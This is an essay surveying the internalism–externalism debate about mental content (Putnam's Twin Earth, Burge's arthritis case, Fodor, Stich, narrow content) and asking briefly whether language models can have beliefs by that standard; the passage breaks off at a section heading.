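# Whether beliefs explain through their relation to the world, and whether language models can be said to understand by that standard

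## The question and the ideas it rests on

People explain each other's actions by citing beliefs and desires. If a woman goes to the kitchen tap, a friend might say that she wanted water and believed that the tap gave water. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1970s about which part of such an explanation accounts for the action. The woman's belief is about a real substance, and it is true or false depending on what comes out of the tap. The explanation may work because of that link to the world. Or it may work only because of a state inside her head that would have sent her to the tap whatever the pipes held, in which case mentioning water just helps a listener identify that state.

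### Attitudes, content and duplicates

*Propositional attitudes* are mental states such as believing, wanting or intending that something is the case. An attitude's *content* is what it represents as being so. A belief's content determines when it is true: the woman's belief is true if the tap gives water and false if it does not. Desires have content too, but while a belief should match the world, a desire is satisfied when the world matches it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls this difference "direction of fit". It also reports that the dominant view, owing largely to Donald Davidson, is that beliefs and desires explain an action by causing it. On an older view, inspired by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe, citing a person's reasons makes sense of what she did, or justifies it, without naming a cause. The causal view raises a problem, because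 whatever moves the woman's legs seems to have to be in her, and the water is outside her.

To find out whether the water matters, philosophers compare a thinker with a *duplicate*, who shares all her intrinsic properties but has different surroundings or a different history. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. For example, a penny's shape is intrinsic, but its being in somebody's pocket is not (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Narrow Mental Content*). *Narrow content* is content that the thinker's intrinsic properties fix completely, so all her duplicates share it. *Broad content* depends partly on her physical or social surroundings. *Externalism* is the view that at least some mental content is broad. *Internalism* is the view that all content is narrow, or at least all the content that matters for explanation.

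Most people would probably start as internalists. It seems easy to imagine, as Descartes did, that our beliefs could stay exactly as they are even if the world were nothing like them. Internalists accept that surroundings cause beliefs, but they disagree with externalists about what makes a belief the particular belief it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* (2002) compares beliefs to cancer, which is an internal condition even when radiation causes it.

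### Twin Earth

The best-known argument against internalism was originally about words. Hilary Putnam's story appears in Putnam (1973), and he published the full version two years later. He challenged a pair of assumptions: that grasping a word's meaning consists in being in a certain psychological state, and that meaning determines the word's extension, the set of things the word is true of. By "psychological state" he meant here a state that does not presuppose the existence of anyone or anything other than the person in it. Ordinary jealousy does not qualify, because a person can be jealous of a rival only if the rival exists.

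In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagined a planet almost exactly like Earth, where people even speak English. The one difference is that the liquid in its lakes, rain and taps has a long and complicated chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same there, but would correct themselves after analysing the liquid.

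Putnam then set the example in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell H2O from XYZ. Oscar1 lives on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth, and they are duplicates down to their feelings and inner monologue. Putnam concluded that Oscar1's word "water" was true of H2O, and Oscar2's of XYZ, just as much in 1750 as in 1950. The two men were in the same psychological state, so that state cannot fix the word's extension.

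Putnam explains why the word excluded XYZ before anyone could tell the difference by looking at how people teach it. A speaker points at a glass and says "this is water". She means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided that stuff is what her community mostly calls water. If the glass turns out to hold gin, she withdraws the definition. Scientists may take a long time to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. An Earth speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have been mistaken, even though nobody could have detected the mistake at the time. This conclusion also depends on what Earth happened to contain. If Earth's lakes had held some H2O and some XYZ, the English word would have covered both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on narrow content observes.

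The story has a well-known flaw, which is that human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar2 cannot be a duplicate of Oscar1. Putnam's other examples avoid this problem. In one, he imagined that only experts can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones, that molybdenum is as common on Twin Earth as aluminium is here, and that the two metals' names are swapped there. Another example involves no science fiction. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two were the same, yet when he said "elm" he meant elms. In both examples, some people can tell the difference and everyone else relies on them. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

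Putnam was willing to suppose that the two Oscars shared all their beliefs, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon pointed out that his argument applies to beliefs as well as words. Oscar1 believes that water quenches thirst, and his belief is true only if H2O quenches thirst. Oscar2 has never seen or heard of water, so his corresponding belief must be about XYZ, which makes it a different belief. A reviewer of *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews credits Burge with correcting Putnam's slogan by holding that meanings are in the head, but that what lies outside the head helps determine which meanings they are. Davidson compared this to sunburn, which is on the skin but counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it.

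### The arthritis case

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) gives an example that doesn't require a second planet. A patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks, correctly, that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He also thinks it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, drops the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

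Burge then imagined the same patient in a different community. From birth until he first reports his fear, the man has the same bodily history, diseases and pains, and he says and hears the same word forms at the same times. But the doctors, dictionary-makers and informed laypeople around him also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, so he is correct to use the word for the ailment in his thigh.

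In this second situation, none of the words the man knows means arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. So he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes that he has some broader ailment there (commentators call it "tharthritis"), and that belief may well be true. His body and inner life are the same in both situations, but the contents of his beliefs differ, only because other people use the word differently. Burge thought the argument would work equally well with a word for an artefact, a colour or an action. If he is right, many beliefs have broad content besides those about substances with a hidden chemistry.

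Both cases rely on the same short argument:

1. Beliefs that are true under different conditions have different contents.
2. The duplicates' beliefs are true under different conditions.
3. The duplicates share all their intrinsic properties.
4. So intrinsic properties do not fix the content of every belief.

Putnam's case, extended to belief, puts the difference down to the physical environment and Burge's to the social one.

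Critics mostly dispute the second premise. Peter Unger suggested that XYZ might be another kind of water, in which case the Oscars could agree after all. Tim Crane argued that Burge's patient has the same dispositions in both situations and so has the same concept, tharthritis, in both. On Crane's account, the patient's belief about his thigh was true, but he used the wrong English word to express it. Gabriel Segal likewise found it odd to credit a man with the concept of arthritis when he does not know that arthritis affects only joints.

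These replies have some force, but they don't fit well with how the patient responds to his doctor. He accepts that he was wrong about his thigh and doesn't protest that he meant something else by the word. His double would have deferred to a doctor just as readily, but the two men's doctors would tell them different things.

Another of Segal's arguments bears more directly on explanation. People have reasoned with and acted on concepts of phlogiston, ghosts and witches, although no such things existed. The environment therefore cannot have supplied the content of those concepts. Segal suspects that if they guide thought and action without getting their content from the environment, the concept of water may too.

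Sources differ on how widely philosophers accept the two cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, serious philosophers now rarely question Burge's view. In a 2009 poll of analytic philosophers, however, 51.1% accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, 20% endorsed internalism, and the rest gave some other answer. An externalist who accepts both cases also need not think that all content is broad. For example, a woman who believes that something exists seems to share that belief with any duplicate of her, no matter how the duplicate's neighbours use the word "exist".

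### From what a belief is to what it explains

Even if both cases succeed, it does not follow that the relation to the world explains anything. The woman at the tap on Earth has a belief about water, and her duplicate on Twin Earth has a belief about XYZ, yet both get up, cross the kitchen and turn the handle with exactly the same movements. An internalist can accept everything Putnam and Burge said about content and still point out that this difference in content did not affect what happened.

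The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on externalism illustrates the worry with a mosquito bite. A mark counts as a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it, so a surgeon's perfect copy is not one. People correctly say that the bite caused the swelling, but the copy would have caused the same swelling, because the chemicals under the skin are the same. Being made by a mosquito is therefore a property of the cause that makes no difference to this effect. A property has *causal relevance* only if it does make a difference. Broad content could likewise be a real feature of a belief that makes no difference to how the believer's body moves. Jerry Fodor took roughly this position in 1987, when he accepted that everyday content is broad but argued from the causal powers of mental states that psychology needs narrow content.

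A defender of broad content might make any of three claims. The *weak claim* is that broad content can explain things. The *moderate claim* is that it explains some things that narrow content cannot. The *strong claim* is that an attitude explains nothing without a relation to the world.

Defending the weak claim requires an answer to the mosquito example. One answer is that broad content gets its causal power from an inner state that accompanies it, as the bite gets its power from the chemicals. That may be enough to make "she believed that the tap gave water" a respectable explanation. But critics can object that the inner state does all the causing, and the answer doesn't support the moderate claim.

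Establishing the moderate claim requires a particular fact that an account based on narrow content explains less well or not at all. Fred Dretske's candidate was how an inner state acquired the function of causing a certain movement, which he thought depends on what the state is about. Timothy Williamson's was what people do over longer periods, when they interact a good deal with their surroundings. The example of the duplicates at their taps refutes neither proposal, because it covers only a few seconds and a few movements.

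The strong claim concerns what it takes to have an attitude at all. Its best-known illustration is Davidson's Swampman. Lightning reduces Davidson to ashes in a swamp, and by coincidence an exact physical replica of him forms at the same moment. The replica walks and talks as he did, but Davidson held that it has no thoughts, because what a person's words and thoughts are about depends, in the most basic cases, on what has caused the person to apply them. Gareth Evans and John McDowell held something similar about thoughts of the form "this is my cat". In their view, if there is no cat, the thinker has only a "mock thought", which seems to have content but has none.

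Phlogiston is a problem for the strong claim if the claim requires a relation to the thing the belief is supposed to be about. It is much less of a problem if some relation to the world is enough, since chemists who believed in phlogiston had worked extensively with fires and metals. Swampman has no such history at the moment he forms. But the Swampman case rests on a verdict that many philosophers do not share, particularly those who think a state's role in reasoning fixes some of its content.

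The strong claim also does not imply the other two. A relation to the world might be a condition of having any beliefs and still explain nothing that the believer does. Similarly, the woman would not have gone to the tap if her grandmother had never been born, but nobody explains the walk by mentioning her grandmother.

### Why the question arises for language models

A language model is a neural network, a system of simple computing units that learns from data by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), the model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns how probable each possible next token is given all the tokens before it, written P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). After "To be or not to", for example, it might rate "be" as the most likely next word. The training text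 often runs to trillions of words from websites, books, articles and other sources, along with computer code. The resulting system continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers then train it further on examples of prompts with suitable responses, and later on people's rankings of its answers, to make it more helpful, honest and harmless.

The woman at the tap has drunk water, while a language model mostly has sentences by people who have drunk it. If the strong claim is right, saying that a model gave an answer because it believed the tap gave water explains nothing unless the model has a relation to the world, so a good deal depends on whether second-hand contact is enough. Millière and Buckner warn against settling the matter too quickly. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a model only predicts tokens from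 the fact that it learned by predicting them. People also rely on second-hand contact. Burge's patient picked up the word "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and Burge still credits him with beliefs about arthritis, though the patient also had the disease in his own joints.

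## Arguments that psychology should ignore the surroundings

Fodor's first reason for leaving the surroundings out of psychology came from thinking about computers. His 1980 paper, which John Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, combines two theories. According to the representational theory of mind, someone who believes that Marvin is melancholy stands in a certain relation to an inner representation with that content, and someone who hopes so stands in a different relation to the same representation. The computational theory adds that mental processes are computations, which operate on these representations only according to their form.

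Fodor admitted that he could not define form exactly. Roughly, a formal operation responds to something like the shape of a symbol, and one can specify it without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. A pocket calculator, for example, adds 2 and 2 the same way whether its user is counting sheep or debts.

### The formality condition

Fodor's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Mental processes are computations on inner representations.
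2. A computation responds only to the form of representations, and never to what they refer to or whether they are true.
3. So what a person's representations refer to makes no difference to her mental processes, unless it also makes a difference to their form.
4. A psychology of how mental states cause behaviour should distinguish between states only where the difference matters to mental processes.
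5. So that kind of psychology should ignore reference and truth.

The *formality condition* requires that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of representations. Fodor called the resulting research policy *methodological solipsism*, a phrase he took from Putnam. A methodological solipsist studies the mind as if its surroundings did not matter, but she does not share the solipsist's belief that nothing exists except herself.

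Fodor thought that psychologists and computer scientists already ignored the surroundings in practice, whatever they said. His main example was a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1971, which Fodor called "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". The program followed instructions in English to rearrange imaginary blocks, reported where they were and made simple plans for moving them. Winograd had arranged the computer's memory as it would have been if the blocks were real, so in Fodor's terms all the machine's beliefs were false, but this had no effect on its computations.

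He also described a machine that answers baseball questions. When asked which National League pitcher had the most wins since Dizzy Dean, it prints that Robin Roberts won 28. A programmer can read this as a statement about Roberts, but her reading plays no part in the computation. Fodor accepted that his own thoughts about Roberts really were about Roberts. He attributed this to how he and Roberts were causally situated in the world, which a computational psychology does not study.

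Someone could accept the first three steps and still ask why psychology should follow the fourth. Fodor's main reason was that behaviour depends on how people represent things to themselves. Oedipus courted Jocasta, who was his mother, as long as he thought of her as Jocasta. When he came to think of her as his mother, the result was a catastrophe. Both representations referred to the same woman, so no one could predict what he would do from knowing only whom he was thinking about.

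The Oedipus case shows that reference is not enough to explain an action, but it doesn't show that reference is unnecessary. Oedipus had two representations of one person, whereas Oscar1 and Oscar2 have representations that are alike in form but refer to different liquids. An externalist can agree with Fodor about Oedipus and still think that a full explanation includes both how he thought of the woman and which woman she was.

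Fodor sketched another argument. The rules "if it is raining, take an umbrella" and "if you believe it is raining, take an umbrella" require different things of someone who wrongly believes that it is raining. But she can't go about following them in different ways, because once she has done her best to find out whether it is raining, she has nothing further to do for either rule. Fodor concluded that there is no mental operation that a person performs if and only if her belief is true.

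That seems right about the person following the rule, but not about someone explaining her behaviour. Fodor himself noted that Jones can do one thing if it is raining and another if Smith believes it is raining. A psychologist studying Smith can likewise distinguish whether it is raining from whether Smith believes it is. The argument limits what Smith's mental processes can respond to, but does not limit what the psychologist may cite to explain Smith's behaviour.

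In *States' rights*, a commentary from the same year, the philosophers Ned Block and Sylvain Bromberger questioned Fodor's idea of form. On his view, two thoughts can differ in content only if their representations differ in form. Block and Bromberger imagined an inner language with a single form "bank", which a system handles with one set of procedures in conversations about money and another in conversations about fishing. The same form then seems to have two contents with different effects.

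Fodor replied that he would count these as two forms, and he called this a boring trick. Block and Bromberger had expected this answer, and objected that if every internal difference that changes a state's effects counts as a difference in form, Fodor's claim becomes almost trivial. They also asked why he excluded meaning along with truth and reference, when his arguments concerned only reference. Fodor hoped that a state's role in inference, together with a theory of truth and reference, would do everything psychology needs a notion of meaning to do, but he admitted he had no argument for this.

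Fodor had no objection in principle to studying how representations relate to things, but he thought it would never work in practice. A psychology of these relations would need laws connecting thoughts with things, so it would have to describe the things in terms that appear in laws, such as "NaCl" rather than "what Granny likes with her herring." Only the other sciences can supply these terms, so psychologists would have to wait until those sciences were complete.

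The view that psychology must wait for the other sciences seems too pessimistic. Chemists worked out the formula for salt long ago, so a psychologist can study how people come to think about salt without waiting for the science of everything else they think about. Biologists learned a good deal about what animals eat before anyone understood the chemistry of food.

### The autonomy argument

The philosopher Stephen Stich gave an argument that doesn't require minds to be computers. Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, imagined a technology for building atom-for-atom copies of people. If such a copy took somebody's place, it would presumably give the same answers and make the same movements as the original would have done. Whatever differs between the two then seems to be no business of a psychology that aims to explain behaviour. For this reason some philosophers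 call it the replacement argument:

1. The properties that psychology uses to explain behaviour are ones that a person shares with every exact duplicate.
2. If one person's belief is true and another person's is false, they are different beliefs.
3. A person and her duplicate can have corresponding beliefs, one of which is true and the other false.
4. So there are many beliefs that psychology cannot use to explain behaviour.

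Stich called the first premise the *principle of psychological autonomy*. It excludes a person's history as well as her surroundings, since a duplicate may have come into existence a moment ago. It also excludes knowledge, if knowing something requires more than being in a certain internal state. Stich imagined Jones writing in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. Jones may have known this, or he may have heard it from someone who was only guessing, but he would have written the same answer either way.

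Stich supported the third premise with four cases. In the first, he believes that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem, and he says so when asked. His newly created copy gives the same answer but has never tasted any wine. In a second case, someone freezes Stich, takes him to Iceland and thaws him a century or two later. He still believes that it is the twentieth century and that there are strawberry farms nearby. Both beliefs are now false, although he is physically the same as when they were true. A third case concerns a belief about another person's birthplace.

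In the last case, set in 1700, one of Stich's ancestors believes a story that lizards dissolve in water. His duplicate on Twin Earth hears a story in the same words, and that story is true, because some lizards do dissolve in XYZ.

Stich pointed out that if this is right, almost no belief a person has about herself could help explain what she does. This troubled him less than it would most people. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, written a little over a decade later and reprinted in his *Collected Papers* (2011), he explained that he had long doubted whether everyday notions of meaning and content were any use to science. Fodor also accepted that psychology should treat duplicates alike, but he wanted to keep beliefs in it, so he needed narrow content.

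The second premise is less secure than it looks. In an appendix to the 1978 paper, Stich discussed two men who each believe that he himself will win the next presidential election. At most one of them is right, yet it is as natural to say that they have the same belief as to say that they have different ones. Stich therefore based the premise on a theory of belief rather than on intuition. The theory holds that a belief relates a person to an abstract object, such as a proposition, which represents the world as being a certain way. Anyone who rejects the theory can accept the autonomy principle without giving up the beliefs.

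Externalists such as Burge reject the first premise instead. Stich had offered little support for it beyond the success of theories that conformed to it and some metaphysical convictions that he left for another paper. In *Staving Off Catastrophe*, a review of Fodor's 1987 book, Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) report that Stich no longer found the premise obvious and was no longer sure it was true.

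A defender of everyday psychology might accept the argument but propose that the ancestor's belief about water consists of a simpler inner belief, which his duplicate shares, plus a relation to water. Stich couldn't rule this out, but he doubted that the inner part would be a belief. The same inner state goes with a false belief on Earth and a true one on Twin Earth, so it seems to have no truth value of its own and to refer to nothing.

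It is also unclear what counts as the same behaviour. If both men test the story, each dips a lizard in a liquid, but only the duplicate dissolves one. Stich could answer that this difference comes from the liquids, not the men. To defend that answer, he would need an account of when two people have the same power to bring something about.

### The argument from causal powers

Fodor tried to provide such an account in 1987. A thing's causal powers are its capacities to produce effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on narrow content sets out his argument along these lines:

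1. Mental states cause behaviour by virtue of their content.
2. A thing's causal powers are intrinsic to it.
3. Broad content is not intrinsic.
4. So mental states must have narrow content, by virtue of which they cause behaviour.

The first premise is close to common sense, and anyone convinced by Twin Earth will accept the third. Most of the dispute is about the second, which has two arguments in its favor.

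One argument is that causation is local. A person's surroundings seem able to affect what she does only by first affecting her. The water in the pipes does not influence the woman at the tap until something reaches her eyes, ears, skin or mouth.

The other reason is that a fair comparison of powers puts both things in the same setting. An astronaut on the Moon can easily lift a hundred-kilogram weight that a person on Earth cannot move. This doesn't make the astronaut stronger, because the stronger person is the one who could lift more in the same place. Similarly, the woman gets water by turning the handle and her duplicate gets XYZ, but if they changed places, each would get what the other had been getting, so by this test they have the same powers.

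Burge rejected both supports. He pointed out that local causation is compatible with broad classification, because how a cause operates doesn't determine which of its features a science uses to classify it. The chemicals in a mosquito bite act locally, for instance, but people still classify the bite by what made it.

Internalists classify brain states by their relations too. Stich, following the philosopher Michael Devitt, observed that nobody could discover the form of an inner representation by examining one bit of the brain in isolation. A brain state's form depends on how it interacts with other states in the same system. Duplicates share these interactions, so this doesn't refute internalism. But an internalist can't object to broad content merely because it is relational. She needs a reason to count relations within the body but not relations to the surroundings.

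Burge objected to Fodor's same-setting test by comparing a heart with a similar organ whose function is to pump waste. If a surgeon could successfully put one in the other's place, the two organs would have the same powers by that test. Biologists could still reasonably distinguish them, because a heart pumps blood in its normal surroundings and the other organ does not. Burge suggested that scientists typically identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. If psychologists do the same, they can distinguish Oscar1, who normally deals with water, from Oscar2, who normally deals with XYZ.

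The heart example is good evidence about how scientists classify things but weaker evidence about what causes their effects, since an internalist can reply that the muscle would squeeze just as hard wherever the surgeon put it. Whether that reply is enough depends on what needs explaining. The muscle explains why fluid is moving through the organ now, but not why an animal with a healthy heart has a good blood supply, which also depends on what the heart is connected to.

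A further objection is that the Oscars' beliefs have different effects if we describe what the men say in terms of what it is about and whether it is true. Jones and colleagues imagined asking both men at what temperature water boils. Each answers, "Water boils at 100°C." Oscar1 is talking about water, and what he says is true. Oscar2 is talking about XYZ, and if XYZ boils at 101°C, what he says is false.

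Fodor replied that this proves too much. By the same reasoning, the two men's brain states would also have different effects and so belong to different types, a result he called "grotesque". Jones and colleagues objected that a brain state may cause Oscar1 to utter a sentence, and in uttering it he may say something true, but it doesn't obviously follow that the brain state caused him to say something true. They also pointed out that Fodor had given no argument that the result would be grotesque. They said they did not understand his longer second reply, and Fodor had told them that he wasn't always sure how it was supposed to go either.

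In 1991 Fodor weakened the second premise and allowed that some extrinsic properties affect causal powers. Being a planet is one, although it depends on a body's relation to a star. Living in a universe where a certain coin landed heads is also extrinsic, but it gives nobody any new powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor's test for separating the two cases is roughly that an extrinsic property is causally irrelevant to any outcome with which it is logically connected.

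Fodor argued that broad content fails the test, and the boiling-point example suggests why. Oscar1's belief about water is meant to explain why he says something about water. But a sentence that expresses a belief about water is, as a matter of logic, about water. The two descriptions seem to go together because of what they mean, not because one thing causes another. An astronomer, by contrast, can't work out by logic alone which comets will hit a planet.

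This version is more plausible than the one from 1987 because it no longer excludes every relation to the surroundings. It is also easier to answer, since an externalist needs only one outcome that broad content helps to explain and that has no such logical connection to that content. By 1995 Fodor no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology.

### Gaukroger's defence

Other philosophers continued to defend the causal argument after Fodor stopped defending it. Gaukroger (2016), in *Why Broad Content Can't Influence Behaviour*, drops Fodor's claims about how sciences classify things and treats the question like a controlled experiment. The experiment would keep a person's intrinsic properties the same, vary her relations to her surroundings and history, and check whether her behaviour changes. If it never does, those relations don't give her mental states their power over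 behaviour. Nobody can run the experiment, so Gaukroger relies on what people would ordinarily expect. She then answers four attempts to show that behaviour would change.

Christopher Peacocke argues that the duplicates already behave differently, since one drinks water and the other drinks XYZ. Gaukroger replies that their surroundings explain the difference. A toaster that nobody has ever plugged in still has the power to make toast, and likewise Oscar1 would drink XYZ if he woke up on Twin Earth.

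Burge had a cleverer case, in which both Oscars are on a spaceship that carries equal amounts of the two liquids. Chloe, who knows where each man grew up, serves the drinks. When they ask for "water", she brings Oscar1 H2O and Oscar2 XYZ. The setting is the same for both men, but their requests have different results. But Gaukroger points out that Chloe is responding to what she has learned about their pasts, and that she can't observe what their thoughts are about. If the men secretly swapped seats while she fetched the drinks, she would give each of them the wrong one. This seems a good answer, because the difference in results depends on Chloe's beliefs about the men.

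Evans described two men in different rooms who both think "my cat is in this room". They are internally alike, but each searches his own room, so we can't predict where each will look without knowing where he is. Gaukroger concedes that her test can't be applied here, since moving one of the men to the other room would also change which room he was thinking about. She thinks this does little harm to her argument. Externalists about concepts such as water usually appeal to a thinker's history, which doesn't change when the thinker is moved. And an observer who knows the two men's inner states and locations can predict everything they will do.

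The last attempt, by Fred Adams, causes Gaukroger the most trouble. Adams held that an intentional action includes the intention behind it, so if the Oscars have different intentions, they perform different actions even when their bodies move in the same way. Gaukroger replies that this assumes intentions have broad content, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. She admits that her own side also assumes part of what is in dispute, because an internalist who counts the actions as the same has assumed that intentions are narrow. She calls the result something of a stalemate.

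Every action differs from every other in some relation. Drinking water at five o'clock is a different event from drinking it at six, but nobody thinks psychology needs a separate category for each. An externalist therefore has to explain why a person's history with H2O matters to psychology when the time of day does not. She can't just appeal to her theory of content because, as Frances Egan observed, the difference in behaviour was supposed to be evidence for the difference in mental states. In *Narrow Content and Wide Psychology*, Rennard (2003) takes the externalist side and treats behaviour as a process that includes the mental states that cause it, along with their content. That position is consistent, but by itself it won't persuade someone who thinks content is narrow.

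### The premise that carries the weight

All three arguments depend on the premise that duplicates share whatever explains their behaviour. Causation is local, but that does not establish the premise, for the reason Burge gave. The same-setting test supports it better, but only if "behaviour" means something that duplicates in the same setting always do alike. Bodily movements fit that description. If psychology has to explain only why a person's hand turned a handle, broad content adds nothing to a full account of her inner state and setting. If psychology also has to explain why she went to get water, the internalist must show that this action involves nothing worth explaining beyond her movements.

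Gaukroger tries to show this by comparing predictions. Suppose an observer knows the inner state of one of the Oscars and that he is on Earth. She can predict that he will drink H2O, and learning which planet he grew up on won't improve the prediction. Now suppose she knows that he grew up on Twin Earth but not that someone has moved him to Earth. She will wrongly predict that he is about to drink XYZ. If she had known only his inner state, she would have made the vaguer but correct prediction that he will drink the local watery liquid.

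The comparison is fair to people who have been secretly moved between planets, but it assumes that the observer already knows the inner state. The friend who expects the woman to go to the tap has never examined her brain. He predicts her movements from knowing that she wants water, which describes her desire by its broad content. Gaukroger could answer that only the narrow part of what the friend knows helps him predict her movements. That answer works only if the woman's desire has a narrow part that someone can describe without mentioning water.

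## Whether a belief divides into an inner part that explains and an outer part that refers

In "The Structure of Content" (in Woodfield 1982, *Thought and object*), Colin McGinn argued that beliefs do have a narrow part of this kind. He distinguished two things that people do with beliefs. When they explain why a woman went to the tap, they treat her belief as a state in her head that helps cause her movements. They treat the same belief as related to things outside her when they ask whether she was right about the tap, and those things determine whether it is true. McGinn concluded that content has two components, one for each purpose.

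The inner component is narrow, so Oscar1 and Oscar2 share it when each thinks that what he calls "water" is wet. Any two people who think "I am cold" likewise share an inner component. The outer component links the thought to H2O or XYZ, or to the person thinking it. On this *two-part view*, externalists are right about truth and reference, while internalists are right about what explains behaviour. If this view is right, the moderate and strong claims are both false, because the component that relates a belief to the world does not explain behaviour.

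### Pierre and his two beliefs about London

The main argument for the view is that the two components can vary separately. The Oscars have the same inner component but different outer ones. To complete the argument, a two-part theorist also needs a case where beliefs about the same thing lead to different actions. Saul Kripke gave a famous example in 1979.

Pierre grows up in France, where he hears about London and forms a belief that he expresses by saying "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to London and learns English from the people around him, without translation. He decides that the city is ugly and says in English, "London is not pretty." He never realises that Londres and London are the same city.

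If we describe Pierre's beliefs only by what they are about, he believes that London is pretty and also that it isn't. Yet he has not reasoned badly. He could think about his two beliefs for years without finding the contradiction, because he doesn't know that "Londres" is London. The description also doesn't help us predict what he will do. If a French friend offered to pay for a holiday in "Londres", Pierre might happily start packing, even though he already lives in London.

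Kripke didn't discuss narrow content or offer a solution, but the two-part view provides a simple one. Pierre's beliefs have the same outer component, because both are about whether the same city is pretty, but they have different inner components, which determine what he infers and does.

The case shows the same thing as Fodor's example of Oedipus, and also that a perfectly rational person can have contradictory beliefs. But it doesn't show that whatever we need besides reference is narrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker agreed that we should distinguish the world as Pierre takes it to be from what people ordinarily express by "London is pretty", but denied that the way a person takes the world to be is any more independent of his surroundings than public language is.

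Stalnaker's objection seems right. Pierre got one idea of the city from what he heard about it in France and the other from living in it. These are facts about his history, so an externalist can use them to tell his beliefs apart. Pierre's case therefore supports the two-part view only in combination with the Oscars' case, where the view depends on the disputed claim that the two Oscars behave alike for the same reason.

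### What the inner part could be

A two-part theorist also has to say what the inner part is. Duplicates must share it, Pierre's two beliefs must differ in it, and it must represent the world in some way to count as content.

One candidate for the inner part is a description the thinker associates with a word. Oscar1 might associate "water" with "the clear, colourless, odourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here". His duplicate on Twin Earth associates the word with the same description, but there it fits XYZ because "around here" refers to a different place. Pierre could likewise associate "Londres" with a city that people in France praised and "London" with the city he lives in.

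The words in the description may have broad content too. Chemists use "liquid" in a technical sense that may not match the look and feel of liquids, and if Burge is right, a speaker can rely on other people for the meaning of nearly any word. A theorist can replace "liquid", "sky" and "lake" with further descriptions, but those contain more words with the same problem. Philosophers have kept trying, but nobody has shown that there are enough purely narrow words to complete the description.

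Thoughts about a particular thing that someone is looking at are also hard to capture with descriptions. Carruthers, in *Content for psychology*, considers a person who looks at a cat and thinks "that cat is lost". This can't mean "the cat in my office is lost", because she might forget that she is in her office and still think "that cat is lost". It can't mean "the cat over there is lost" either, because in a hall of mirrors she might wonder whether the cat is over there. John Searle suggested something closer to "the cat causing these experiences", but a small child can think that a cat is lost before she has any concept of an experience.

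Block proposed a different candidate in "Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology" (1986). The *conceptual role* of a representation is the part it plays in a person's reasoning and decisions, between what she senses and what she does. The idea is easiest to see with a logical word. Suppose that somebody has an inner symbol "\*" and tends to reason as follows:

- from P and Q, she concludes P\*Q;
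- from P\*Q, she concludes P;
- from P\*Q, she concludes Q.

It seems reasonable to say that her symbol means "and", and perhaps its having that meaning consists only in her using it this way. Conceptual role also distinguishes Pierre's beliefs from each other. He readily infers "I am in an ugly city" from "I am in London", but he draws no such conclusion about Londres.

The method works less well for words such as "water". Almost anything a person believes about water can affect what she infers about it, so if every inference contributes to meaning, learning one new fact about rivers changes the meaning of her word "water" and many other words. No two people would then mean quite the same thing by any word, and we could not distinguish a change of mind from a change of meaning. Conceptual role also includes the mistakes people make in reasoning. The meaning of "and" seems to determine what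 a person ought to infer, which a description of what she tends to infer does not.

Block himself raised the most serious doubt by asking "is narrow content really content?" If we know the conceptual role of "water" for Oscar1, we know which of his thoughts lead to which others, but not what would make any of them true. We could know every step in his reasoning without knowing that he was thinking about a liquid. Block thought conceptual role helps to determine content, but left open whether it is also a kind of content.

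Stephen White (1982) and Fodor (1987) suggested identifying the inner component by what it is supposed to do. Oscar1 and Oscar2 share something that gives a thought about H2O on Earth and a thought about XYZ on Twin Earth. So we can treat narrow content as a mathematical function that takes an environment as input and gives a broad content as output. The input has to include the environment where the thinker acquired his concepts. If Oscar1 woke up on Twin Earth tomorrow, he would still be thinking about H2O, at least for a while, and would mistake the local liquid for it.

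This proposal guarantees that duplicates share their narrow contents, but we learn very little from it about what they share. Fodor admitted that we can't put narrow content into words, because English words have broad content. Narrow content is also neither true nor false until someone supplies an environment, so Block's doubt applies here too. Nearly any rule that assigns contents to environments would qualify as a narrow content, including rules no human mind could follow.

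Valerie Walker and Stich tried to express narrow content with a bracket notation. On Stich's version, "he believes [that water is wet]" applies to anyone whose brain state has the broad content that water is wet, and to that person's duplicates everywhere. But this notation groups together everyone who shares a broad content, so it puts Oscar1 with an expert chemist. It also doesn't distinguish Pierre's two ways of thinking about London, and that difference was the main reason for wanting an inner component.

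Carruthers makes a similar complaint about Fodor's function. Someone at the opera who doesn't know what Pavarotti looks like might, while watching him, believe "that man is fat" but doubt "Pavarotti is fat". Carruthers argues that the two thoughts involve the same function, because each is about whichever man is causally connected to it. Fodor could reply that the functions differ, since in some environments one man causes the first thought and another man causes the second. That seems correct, but it separates the thoughts only by treating them as two symbols with two causes, and it doesn't explain how either thought presents the man to her.

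### Can narrow content be true or false?

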